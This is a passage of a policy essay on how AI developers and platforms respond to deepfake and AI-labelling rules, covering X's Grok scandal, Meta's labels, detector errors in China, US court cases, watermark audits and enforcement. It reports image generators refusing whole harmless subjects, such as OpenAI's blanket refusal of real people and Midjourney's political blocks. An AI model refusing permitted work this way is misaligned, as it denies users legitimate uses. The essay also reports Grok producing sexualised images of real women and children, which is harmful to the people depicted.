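Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, is built into the social network X, which xAI owned during these events. In July 2025 xAI released a new image and video tool with a "spicy" mode that allowed adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. From December, the press and regulators reported that people were using Grok to turn photos of real women and children into sexualised images, which were spreading on X.

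Researchers cited in *Fortune* found thousands of such images an hour (Nolan, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

X first treated the matter as one of role. It warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, as the law firm Crowell & Moring recounts. This put the responsibility on users and left the tool unchanged. Over the next week the company imposed several restrictions:

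| Date in January 2026 | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Only paying subscribers can ask Grok for images in public replies on X | Image editing elsewhere on X, and the separate Grok app |
| 14 | The Grok account on X refuses to put real people in revealing clothing, for paying and free users alike | The separate app |
| 14 | X blocks the creation of such images in places where they are illegal | Places where they are legal |
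| Same week | X says the block will cover every Grok product, including the app | Places where they are legal |

The restriction to subscribers had no basis in any legal definition, since none of the laws involved distinguishes between paying and non-paying users. X's stated aim was to stop anonymous abuse, according to DW, and a subscriber with a credit card on file is easier to identify. But free users could still make images in the separate app, as TechSpot reported. Liz Kendall, the UK technology secretary, called the change "monetizing abuse".

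The second restriction was broader than most laws. X applied it to its Grok account everywhere, including in countries where a fake picture of an adult in a bikini is legal. It was also broader than the ban the EU adopted later that year, which does not cover most pictures of people in swimwear. The bikini had become the symbol of the scandal, and X's restriction followed the public complaint more closely than it followed any statute.

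Only the block by location was tied to the law, at least in principle. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) quotes Musk as saying that Grok's operating principle was to obey the laws "of any given country or state". Yet the UK block depended on a law still being planned, according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026), in *Grok chatbot hosted on X platform said to be rejecting deepfake requests*, understood the new refusals to apply in the EU and the UK.

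Grok did not work as announced. On the morning of 15 January, people in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear, according to reports that Taylor Wessing cites. That afternoon, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still edit images on X, although this was supposed to be limited to subscribers. These gaps may only be the result of haste, since the company was changing several products in a few days.

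The order of events suggests that X was reacting to pressure, some of it legal. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, two days before the broader restrictions. The Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and ministers were openly discussing a ban on X. Several countries blocked Grok or opened their own inquiries, according to LexisNexis. Such threats can make a company act quickly without specifying which images to block, so X had to decide that itself.

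The EU's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images cannot explain the January changes, because it took effect almost eleven months later, on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act partly because of Grok, so in this case the developer's conduct shaped the definition.

Regulators could already act under older laws. The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle argues that this duty should have helped prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of the ones it has. In the UK, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

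Restrictions that a company adopts under pressure may weaken once attention moves on. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on the Grok platform. The filters may have been failing, or the company may not have removed older images. Which of these happened has mattered in the EU since 2 December. If a general image generator foreseeably and reproducibly makes intimate images of real people without their consent, its provider now needs reasonable technical safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse.

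## Labelling and blocking more than the law requires

When X stopped Grok from putting real people in swimwear, it blocked pictures that most laws allowed. Other companies have also gone past the legal minimum, by labelling photographs that AI barely changed, hiding posts that people wrote themselves or refusing to draw any politician. This can be sensible when a legal definition is unclear, because an unnecessary label or refusal may do a company less harm than risking a fine. But companies also want to avoid bad publicity and angry users, and several of the best-known measures began before any law required them.

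### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta's policy on manipulated media, by contrast, at first covered too little. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, edited to loop one moment and suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* explains that the clip did not break the policy because nobody had used AI to alter it. The Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed. It also recommended that Meta label misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it.

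In May 2024, Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label, which its systems applied using the metadata that editing programs write into a file. A photographer who removed a speck of dust with one of Photoshop's AI tools could therefore get the same label as someone who had generated the whole picture. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024), a photo could carry the label even if AI had left 99% of it untouched.

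After photographers complained, Meta changed the wording of its labels to "AI info" in July 2024. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reported that Meta said the old labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations". The detection method stayed the same, so Maginative's *Meta Changes AI Labels to Clear Up User Confusion* warned that slightly edited photos might still get the tag.

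In a larger change that September, Meta moved the label for pictures that AI tools have only edited into the post's menu, where few viewers will look. Wholly generated pictures keep a visible label. Users must also disclose realistic synthetic content that could mislead people, and Meta usually labels the output of its own AI tools automatically.

The law probably had little to do with the excess labels. The EU's labelling duty began more than two years later, and under the Commission's guidelines, removing dust spots does not require even a hidden mark. The Digital Services Act's provision on marking realistic fakes already applied, and may have encouraged Meta to do some labelling. Meta labelled too much because it could easily read metadata but could not easily tell how much an image had been edited. It narrowed the visible label after creators complained, while the legal definitions stayed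 the same. Most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, so it may also have worried about brands whose retouched product photos carried the label, but its public explanation was about users.

### Human work flagged as AI in China

Chinese platforms have a stronger legal reason to label too much. Since September 2025 they have had to label uploads they suspect are AI-generated, and the regulator punishes missing labels more readily than mistaken ones. A platform that wrongly labels a person's own work usually faces only that person's complaint. In April 2026 the regulator publicly ordered two apps and a website owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to fix their labelling, according to Invezz's *China flags ByteDance platforms over AI content labelling violations* (2026).

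Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes on a large platform. The social network Rednote (Xiaohongshu) receives over 9 million posts a day, according to OCPL. If people made 8 million of them without AI and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of those, it would mislabel 80,000 posts a day. OCPL describes frequent complaints from Rednote and Weibo users who wrote their own posts but followed popular templates, which can make human writing look automated.

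An illustrator known as Shuixing posted a commissioned picture on Rednote and got the notice "may contain AI". According to Qian's *Prove You're Human*, the platform's software and human reviewers both struggled to decide whether AI had been used. On 29 October 2025, Shuixing drew a full illustration on a livestream to settle a bet with another illustrator who doubted the work, but the accuser was still not convinced.

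Courts have started to rule on what platforms owe users whose posts they treat as AI-generated. In a case the Beijing Internet Court published in September 2025, a user named Tang had posted a short answer advising students to learn to drive during a holiday. The platform decided that the answer was unlabelled AI text, hid it and silenced the account for a day. It then rejected Tang's appeal. Its human reviewers had looked for very obvious signs of human emotion, a test the court found unscientific and unpersuasive.

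National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the court's reasoning that users should normally offer some initial evidence of their own authorship, such as drafts or source files. Tang had written the answer on the spot and had no such evidence, so the platform had to explain its decision. It produced only its algorithm's filing record, which the court could not connect to the post. The court ordered the platform to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records. The platform appealed, then withdrew the appeal.

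The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it allows platforms to keep using detectors. The dispute arose under the platform's own community rules, before the 2025 measures took effect. Those measures require a label on suspected AI content, but this platform hid the post and punished its author.

Business motives also explain some of the strictness. Between January and April 2026, Rednote acted on more than a million cases of AI misconduct, over 800,000 of which were accounts that AI ran automatically. OCPL thinks this goes well beyond what the state requires, and that Rednote does it because it depends on contact between real people. Platforms that earn money from traffic volume have less reason to be strict.

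Some wrongful flags are unrelated to the labelling rules. *AI Content Detection Systems Mislabel Human Work* (2026), an OECD entry in an incident database, describes students in China whose universities penalised them after detectors misjudged their papers. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Image generators that refuse whole subjects

Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI set its image generator to refuse requests for pictures of any real person. It estimated that ChatGPT turned down 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden, JD Vance and Tim Walz in the month before the vote, according to PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Rejected 250,000 Image Generation Requests of US Election Candidates* (2024). The figure does not show how many of the pictures would have deceived anyone, because the rule covered harmless pictures,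 such as a birthday card, as well as deceptive ones, such as a fake arrest.

OpenAI said these limits were "especially important in an elections context" and helped to prevent deceptive or harmful use. Midjourney, a rival image generator, began blocking pictures of Biden and Trump in March 2024. The company sells subscriptions, and political images brought it controversy and little revenue. Its chief executive, David Holz, said it was time to "put some foots down on election-related stuff for a bit", according to PBS's *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* (2024). He also said he didn't really care about political speech and that it was not Midjourney's purpose, according to Nover's *Midjourney quiets down politics*.

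State election laws, which mostly target people who spread fakes near an election, required neither block. OpenAI's rule applied year-round, whether or not the picture was realistic.

OpenAI's next step is better evidence that the rule was the company's choice. In March 2025 it began allowing images of public figures, with an opt-out for those who objected. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by the company's head of model behaviour, describes the change as a move from "blanket refusals" to a more precise approach that concentrates on real-world harm. OpenAI's reasons, quoted by Willison, included allowing educational, historical, satirical and political uses. The state election laws were still on the books, so a change in the law cannot explain the new policy.

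For the 2026 elections, OpenAI chose a narrower method. According to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, users who request an image that shows election interference or may discourage voting get a cartoon instead of a realistic image. A cartoon of stuffed ballot boxes would fall outside most deepfake definitions. OpenAI said it wanted to stop people from mistaking an imagined scene for documentary evidence, which is also the aim of those definitions. Politicians had been asking for such measures even though no law required them. Senator Mark Warner, for example, sent technology companies a list of recommendations in March (Bernard, 2026).

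Developers sometimes also block depictions of particular people after complaints. In October 2025 OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in its video app Sora 2 after his daughter, Bernice King, called some of the videos demeaning, according to Fortune (2025). Concern for its reputation is the obvious explanation, but King's estate also had some legal support. Georgia's highest court decided in 1982, in a case about plastic busts of King, that a person's right to control commercial use of their likeness survives death. That right does not depend on any definition of a deepfake.

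### What extra labels do to readers

A label affects more than the post that carries it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the US and the EU the same 24 social media posts. Each post combined a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made picture. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI pictures, and the last saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts. Participants said whether they believed each claim.

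The table compares people who saw labels with people who did not. The study reports the first figure, and the other two are estimates from the coefficients of its statistical model.

| Post | Change in belief when the feed had labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | Down about 3 percentage points, from 18% to 15% |
| True claim, AI picture | Down about 5 points |
| False claim, human-made picture | Up about 3 points |
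| True claim, human-made picture | No detectable change |

Participants seem to have read "AI-generated" as "false" and no label as "true". The labels made people a little better at rejecting AI-made fakes and a little worse at two other judgements. To measure the overall result, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a score of how well people tell true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a person believes, F is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A person who believes true and false claims at the same rate scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A person who believes 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones scores about 0.48, and would score about 0.42 if they believed 26% of the false ones instead. The drop is small and only just statistically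 significant.

The setting may have exaggerated people's reliance on labels, because the instructions asked them to look for false claims. The researchers also had to rewrite captions to get enough true claims with AI pictures, since such posts are still rare. But real users spend only seconds on a post, so they may rely on labels even more.

Missing labels led the third group to catch fewer of the false claims with AI pictures. The researchers found no clear effect from putting an AI label on a human-made picture, though each person saw very few of these. The experiment therefore gives little direct support to the photographers' fear that a wrong label discredits a real photo, but it suggests that labelling harmless AI pictures makes true posts less believable.

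Other studies support part of this. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a text article on a sample chosen to represent British adults. The half who saw an AI label thought the article less accurate, but the label's other effects were limited. An earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi found that labels reduced trust in news headlines, even true or human-written ones, because readers assumed AI had written the whole text. It did not find that unlabelled headlines gained credibility.

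Labelling some content can make unlabelled content seem more credible, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. They first found it with fact-checking warnings, where readers assumed that a story without a warning had passed a check. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the effect persisted even after researchers explained the warning policy. It also describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people, in which naming AI as the writer lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Labelling every post might therefore do less damage to trust in any one post, but the labels would no longer help readers choose between posts.

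### The free speech cases

The legal objection to broad deepfake laws in the United States is that they lead people and platforms to suppress lawful speech to avoid liability. Christopher Kohls, who used a cloned voice in a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, challenged two 2024 California laws on this ground in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

AB 2839 restricted the distribution of deceptive election content, including AI-made images of candidates. It allowed parody only with a notice in letters as large as the largest other text in the video. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024. He thought it reached well beyond false statements that cause legally recognised harm, and noted that the notice would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video. In August 2025 he struck the law down on free speech grounds.

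AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). A platform unsure about a clip would have had good reason to delete it, since the legal risk came from leaving clips up. Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a conservative legal group, argues in its appeal brief that the law encouraged platforms to censor political speech aggressively. The judge did not decide that point and struck the law down because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post.

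AB 2655 had little chance to change platforms' behaviour, because it lasted only from January to August 2025 and there was no statewide candidate election in that time. The case therefore shows what lawyers expected platforms to do under a broad definition, not what platforms did.

Minnesota's election law has survived so far, mainly on procedural grounds:

| Law | Outcome to date | Has a court decided the free speech question? |
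|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839, distribution of election fakes | Struck down in August 2025 | Yes, against the law |
| California AB 2655, removal by platforms | Struck down in August 2025; the parties filed appeal briefs in March 2026 | No |
| Minnesota election deepfake law | In force; an appeal court refused to suspend it in February 2026 | No |
| Minnesota nudification ban | In force since August 2026; a judge refused to suspend it in September | No |

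Minnesota state representative Mary Franson waited 16 months after the state's ban on political deepfakes passed before asking the court to suspend it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The appeal court took the delay as a sign that the matter was not urgent, though it accepted that she had the right to sue. X Corp. also challenged the law. In December 2025, a judge dismissed its Section 230 claim because the company lacked standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the question to sue. X's free speech claim is on hold, according to FindLaw.

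The nudification ban puts more pressure on developers because it covers the tool itself. MPR News (2026) reported that a company could face a penalty of $500,000 for each unlawful use. If people in Minnesota asked an image editor for 100,000 photo edits in a month, and its filter failed once per 10,000 edits, the ten resulting images could cost the company $5 million. Refusing every request to change someone's clothing might well be cheaper, even though most such requests are harmless.

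xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. It said that it already prohibited nude deepfakes made without consent, and that the law would restrict its users' freedom of speech. The judge refused to suspend the ban because xAI had waited so long, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later. xAI may have a harder case than Kohls did, since courts protect political satire much more strongly than intimate images of people who never agreed to them.

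### The case for a broad definition

Supporters of broad definitions worry about what narrow ones miss. The looped Biden clip fell outside Meta's policy only because its maker had used ordinary editing. The Commission reads the EU definition broadly for the same reason. Minnesota's lawyers similarly defend the nudification ban by arguing that the state has to act against the tools that let nudified images spread.

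A broad definition also does less harm if labelling has little downside for the person who does it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups, so an honest campaigner would lose little by labelling it. But a label would also do little to make a dishonest campaigner's message less persuasive, which weakens the argument that such labels protect the public.

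Labels that warn of possible deception may work better than labels that only state how something was made. According to the research survey in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels about AI origin alone hardly changed whether people intended to share or engage with the posts. A broad definition of synthetic content leads mostly to labels about origin, while a definition limited to deceptive content leads to fewer, more informative labels but requires somebody to judge every post.

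The harm a label does also depends on its form and on what else happens to the post. A full-screen notice can ruin a parody. Rednote warns users that it will limit the reach of AI content they fail to label, which hurts creators whose work its detector wrongly flags as AI. A hidden mark does little harm while it stays hidden, but photographers had trouble when Meta turned hidden metadata into a visible label. From January 2027, California's rules for large platforms may also lead to a visible label on a retouched portrait that a cautious developer has marked.

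## What audits show about developers who do not comply

A developer that ignores a legal duty changes nothing, so it leaves less evidence than one that redesigns a product to comply. Researchers can still test whether a tool's output carries a mark, or search a company's website for a notice the law requires. But a missing mark or notice does not prove a violation, because the law may not have required one from that company.

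### Image generators before the EU duty began

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 widely used image generators more than a year before Article 50 of the AI Act applied. They picked the systems from Google search results, Apple's App Store and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and made at least two images with each. One prompt asked for a PhD student, and the other usually asked for a deepfake of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They then inspected the files' metadata, ran the publicly available watermark detectors, and read the systems' documentation and code.

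They found machine-readable marking in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%. The rate depended heavily on who had built the model:

| Type of system | Tested | With marking |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own model in its own app, such as ChatGPT | 10 | 8 |
| An app that openly uses another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Models and apps hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| An app that does not disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |

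Five of the 19 systems counted in the 38% marked only some of their images, so the figure is generous. But it may also be too low, because the researchers could not detect watermarks that developers kept secret, and saving an image from a system without a download button may have removed its metadata. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark. Only Google's Gemini used both, as the EU's Code of Practice now normally expects.

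Small app companies could have added watermarks cheaply, because Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose models many of the apps used, rely on a free watermarking library. The researchers still found no watermark in many apps built on those models. Large developers had their own reasons to mark output. Several also run social networks or search engines, and developers may want to keep AI images out of their future training data.

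The study's other headline figure, that 8% of systems had adequate deepfake labels, is weaker evidence about compliance. Nine systems put a visible label on their images, but five of them let users remove it, in some cases by paying for a subscription. Rijsbosch and colleagues treated most app companies as deployers as well as providers. Under the Commission's later guidelines, the labelling duty falls on whoever uses the app professionally, so a company that leaves labelling to its customers may not be breaking the rules.

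### Uploads after 2 August 2026

The same three researchers took part in a larger audit after the EU duties began, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). On 21 September 2026, the team used ten popular tools to make 17 photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Nine of the tools put a machine-readable signal in their files. For the tenth, Luma, the audit found only a visible watermark. That was not necessarily a breach, because systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking, and Luma may use a signal that the four public checks could not read.

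The new test's nine out of ten is not directly comparable with the earlier 38%, because most of the tools tested come from large developers, and eight of the ten large developers in the earlier study were already marking their images. The new test left out the small apps that had done worst, so it cannot show whether the law changed their behaviour.

The researchers then posted the files on four platforms and checked after 24 hours whether each platform had added an AI label:

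| Platform | Files uploaded | Labelled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 |
| X | 17 | 7 |
| YouTube (video only) | 8 | 5 |
| **Total** | **59** | **36** |

The platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads from developers other than Luma, about two-thirds. In the other third, the developer had marked the file but the platform did not act on the mark. YouTube missed the videos from OpenAI and Grok but labelled the one from Luma, perhaps because YouTube had introduced its own detection system in May.

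Files from two tools, Kling AI and HappyHorse, carried a metadata field called "AIGC" with the value 1, which matches the hidden label China requires for content known to be AI-generated. The four platforms labelled only four of the 11 uploads of these files. A developer can therefore follow the Chinese format and still produce files that platforms elsewhere fail to recognise.

Most of the original signals were also missing when the researchers downloaded their posts, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could read. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added its own signal to downloaded files. Someone who saves a labelled video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore unintentionally strip the metadata.

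Labelling seems to have improved since the news site Indicator ran a similar test earlier in 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that Instagram then labelled 14% of uploads, TikTok about a third and YouTube roughly half. Indicator used only models from Meta, Google and OpenAI, so the results are not directly comparable.

For the same audit, the researchers also checked what ordinary users see. In late August they collected 10,722 posts by searching for words such as "war", "police" and "deepfake", and examined 500 by hand. Using the Commission's guidelines, they identified 43 deepfakes among posts found through words related to public risks. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) carried a platform label. With so few posts, the true share for this kind of content could be between about 20% and 47%. The researchers initially disagreed about whether a post was a deepfake in roughly one case in six, then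 settled their differences.

The other 29 posts cannot all be counted as violations. Platforms have no direct duty to label deepfakes, and a researcher usually cannot tell from a post whether the person behind it was acting professionally and so had to label it.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, another law whose scope outsiders cannot check, has a longer record. It has been in force since July 2023 and covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The duties fall on employers, although most license the software from a vendor.

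New York City's AI hiring law covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

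Suppose two banks license the same program for scoring job applications. The law applies to the first bank because it gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, more than the interview (35%) or references (25%). The law does not apply to the second, which gives the score 35% and the interview 40%. Candidates cannot see these weights, and the first bank could avoid the law by moving a few percentage points from the score to the interview.

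*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the first large check of employers' compliance. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

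Of the 391 employers, 18 had published an audit report and 13 a notice to candidates. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses.

These numbers do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. *Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

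- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
- It sends notices to candidates by email or post.
- It has published the documents where nobody can find them.

The first reason is lawful and the fifth is a breach. The third is lawful if the employer applied the definition correctly, which only someone with access to its hiring process can judge. The study's title refers to this situation, in which outsiders can count companies that comply but not companies that don't.

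Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, because of the law. That answer is better evidence of a legal effect than the low publication rate, because the same company behaved differently in two places and gave the law as its reason. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, its tool was outside the definition, so the law may not have required the audit.

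Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum, but US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Of the 386 ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below that level, and some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. The published reports therefore probably make the tools in use look fairer than they are.

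### What the city's inspectors missed

Unlike the students, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, can ask employers how they use a tool. In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. According to DLA Piper's summary, the department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, and 75% never reached the department.

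The 17 are potential problems that the comptroller's staff found by reviewing documents, and one company may account for several of them. The count can't be used to estimate how many employers in the city break the law, because the review began with companies that had published something. It would have left out any employer that wrongly decided the law did not apply to it.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) notes that the department received very few complaints in those two years. This does not show compliance, because a rejected candidate who gets no notice cannot know that software scored the application, and a complaint about it would probably have gone to the wrong office. Because the department lacked technical staff, it had arranged for the city's technology office to help decide whether a tool met the definition, but it made little use of that help.

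The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. It also has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

### Why a mark or notice may be missing

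A developer may not comply because it does not know about the law, finds compliance too expensive, expects no penalty or believes that the definition does not cover its product. The evidence for each explanation differs between the two laws.

The definition explains little of the image generators' non-compliance, because each system made a new picture from a written request, which is about as clear a case of synthetic content as Article 50 has. Ignorance of the law is a more plausible explanation for the smaller companies. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only three of the 40 providers whose country they recorded were based in the EU, and a developer in Vietnam or Pakistan may not keep up with European law. Developers that do know the law are unlikely to be deterred by the cost of marking software, since a free library exists, but they may be deterred by customers who want unmarked images.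 Some companies charged for removing visible labels, so they evidently expected customers to pay for it.

In New York, the definition may explain a great deal, since 23 employers said it did not cover them. But an employer that ignores the law has good reason to say the same. Expected enforcement also matters. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. An employer that expected the maximum penalty and put its chance of being caught at one in 32, the rate at which the department found problems in its review, would have expected to pay about $17,000. That could easily be less than the cost of an audit and the lawsuits a bad result might bring. Most employers faced a smaller chance of being caught, because the department did not review them.

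Retesting the same 50 image generators now that the grace period is over would help to separate these explanations. If the small apps had started marking their images since August and the large developers had not changed their practices, the duty would be a likely cause. The evidence would be stronger still if the only apps that had changed were those that advertise to Europeans.

### Enforcement in the EU

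The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and seek access to them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the responsible unit has 36 people.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of these providers in the EU, describes the requests from their side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He says the Office had been very cooperative until August, but now expected providers to have checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk, and to have their documents ready. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their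 safety duties. A request for information is an early step and does not mean that the Office suspects a breach.

These requests go to companies that already appear to be in scope, so a developer that has quietly concluded that its model falls below the threshold may never receive one. The Office also has channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, which could reveal such cases. Whistleblowers can help because an employee who has seen the training records knows more about a model's compute than an outside auditor does.

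National authorities police most of the small image apps. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines, while member states handle the rest. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The systems with the weakest marking in 2025 are therefore largely the responsibility of the authorities that were slowest to prepare.

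### Who signed the codes

On 30 July, the European Commission published the first list of signatories to the Code of Practice on marking and labelling, with more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI. The number is hard to compare with the 50 image generators, because the Code is also open to companies that publish AI content and have only the labelling duty. Signatories promise to follow the Code's measures, but nobody has yet had time to check whether they do.

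The separate code for general-purpose models had about two dozen signatories when those duties began in August 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

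Companies may lawfully refuse to sign the code, but they must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way. Meta objected to the code's requirements for providers, and it has since published the training summaries that the Act requires for Muse Spark and Muse Image. Counting non-signatories as non-compliant would therefore misclassify Meta on at least that duty.

### Enforcement in China

China's internet regulator reports its work mostly in totals. In June 2025 it announced that the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI, begun in April, had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed some 960,000 items of content and acted against about 3,700 accounts. These totals do not separate missing labels from the campaign's other targets, which included apps that undress people in photos and tutorials for making illegal tools. The campaign also came before the labelling measures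 of September 2025, so its results do not show how well developers follow those measures.

Such totals rise when more people break the rules or when the regulator looks harder. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from them without knowing how many products and posts the officials checked. The regulator's April 2026 order to two ByteDance apps and a website is better evidence of why developers don't comply, though it concerns only one company. ByteDance has lawyers, money and its own AI models, so it probably did not break the labelling rules out of ignorance or because it could not afford to follow them.

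## How lawmakers redraw a line after developers respond

Regulators can enforce a law only against the developers its definition covers. If a definition leaves out a harmful product or includes a harmless one, lawmakers can change its wording or add another law, and regulators can change how they read it. The clearest reaction to avoidance so far came from the US Commerce Department, which stopped using connection speed as a test in its chip export rule after Nvidia slowed a chip's connection to stay within the limit. AI definitions, by contrast, have mostly changed because models no longer fit them or because companies could not tell what they covered.

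Developers plan training runs and product launches months ahead, so a change to a legal definition can make their preparations useless.

### Updating the number

The European Commission raised one of its compute thresholds before it had applied to anyone. In a working paper published for consultation in 2025, it proposed treating models as general-purpose from 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines of 18 July 2025 raised this to 10^23. The Commission also added a condition on what the model can produce, such as text or images, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. A model with 1 billion parameters would have crossed the proposed threshold after about 1.7 trillion training tokens, but crosses the final one after about 17 trillion.

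Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above even the higher threshold, and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Developers learned the final threshold about two weeks before the duties began. A company that had relied on the working paper and prepared paperwork for a model at 5 × 10^22 FLOP did not need that paperwork after all, unless the model was unusually capable.

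The 10^25 threshold for systemic-risk models is harder to change because it is in the Act itself. EU negotiators agreed on it in 2023. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts today's leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. The presumption of systemic risk therefore now covers many models well behind the most advanced ones.

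Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will cross fixed thresholds by the end of 2028:

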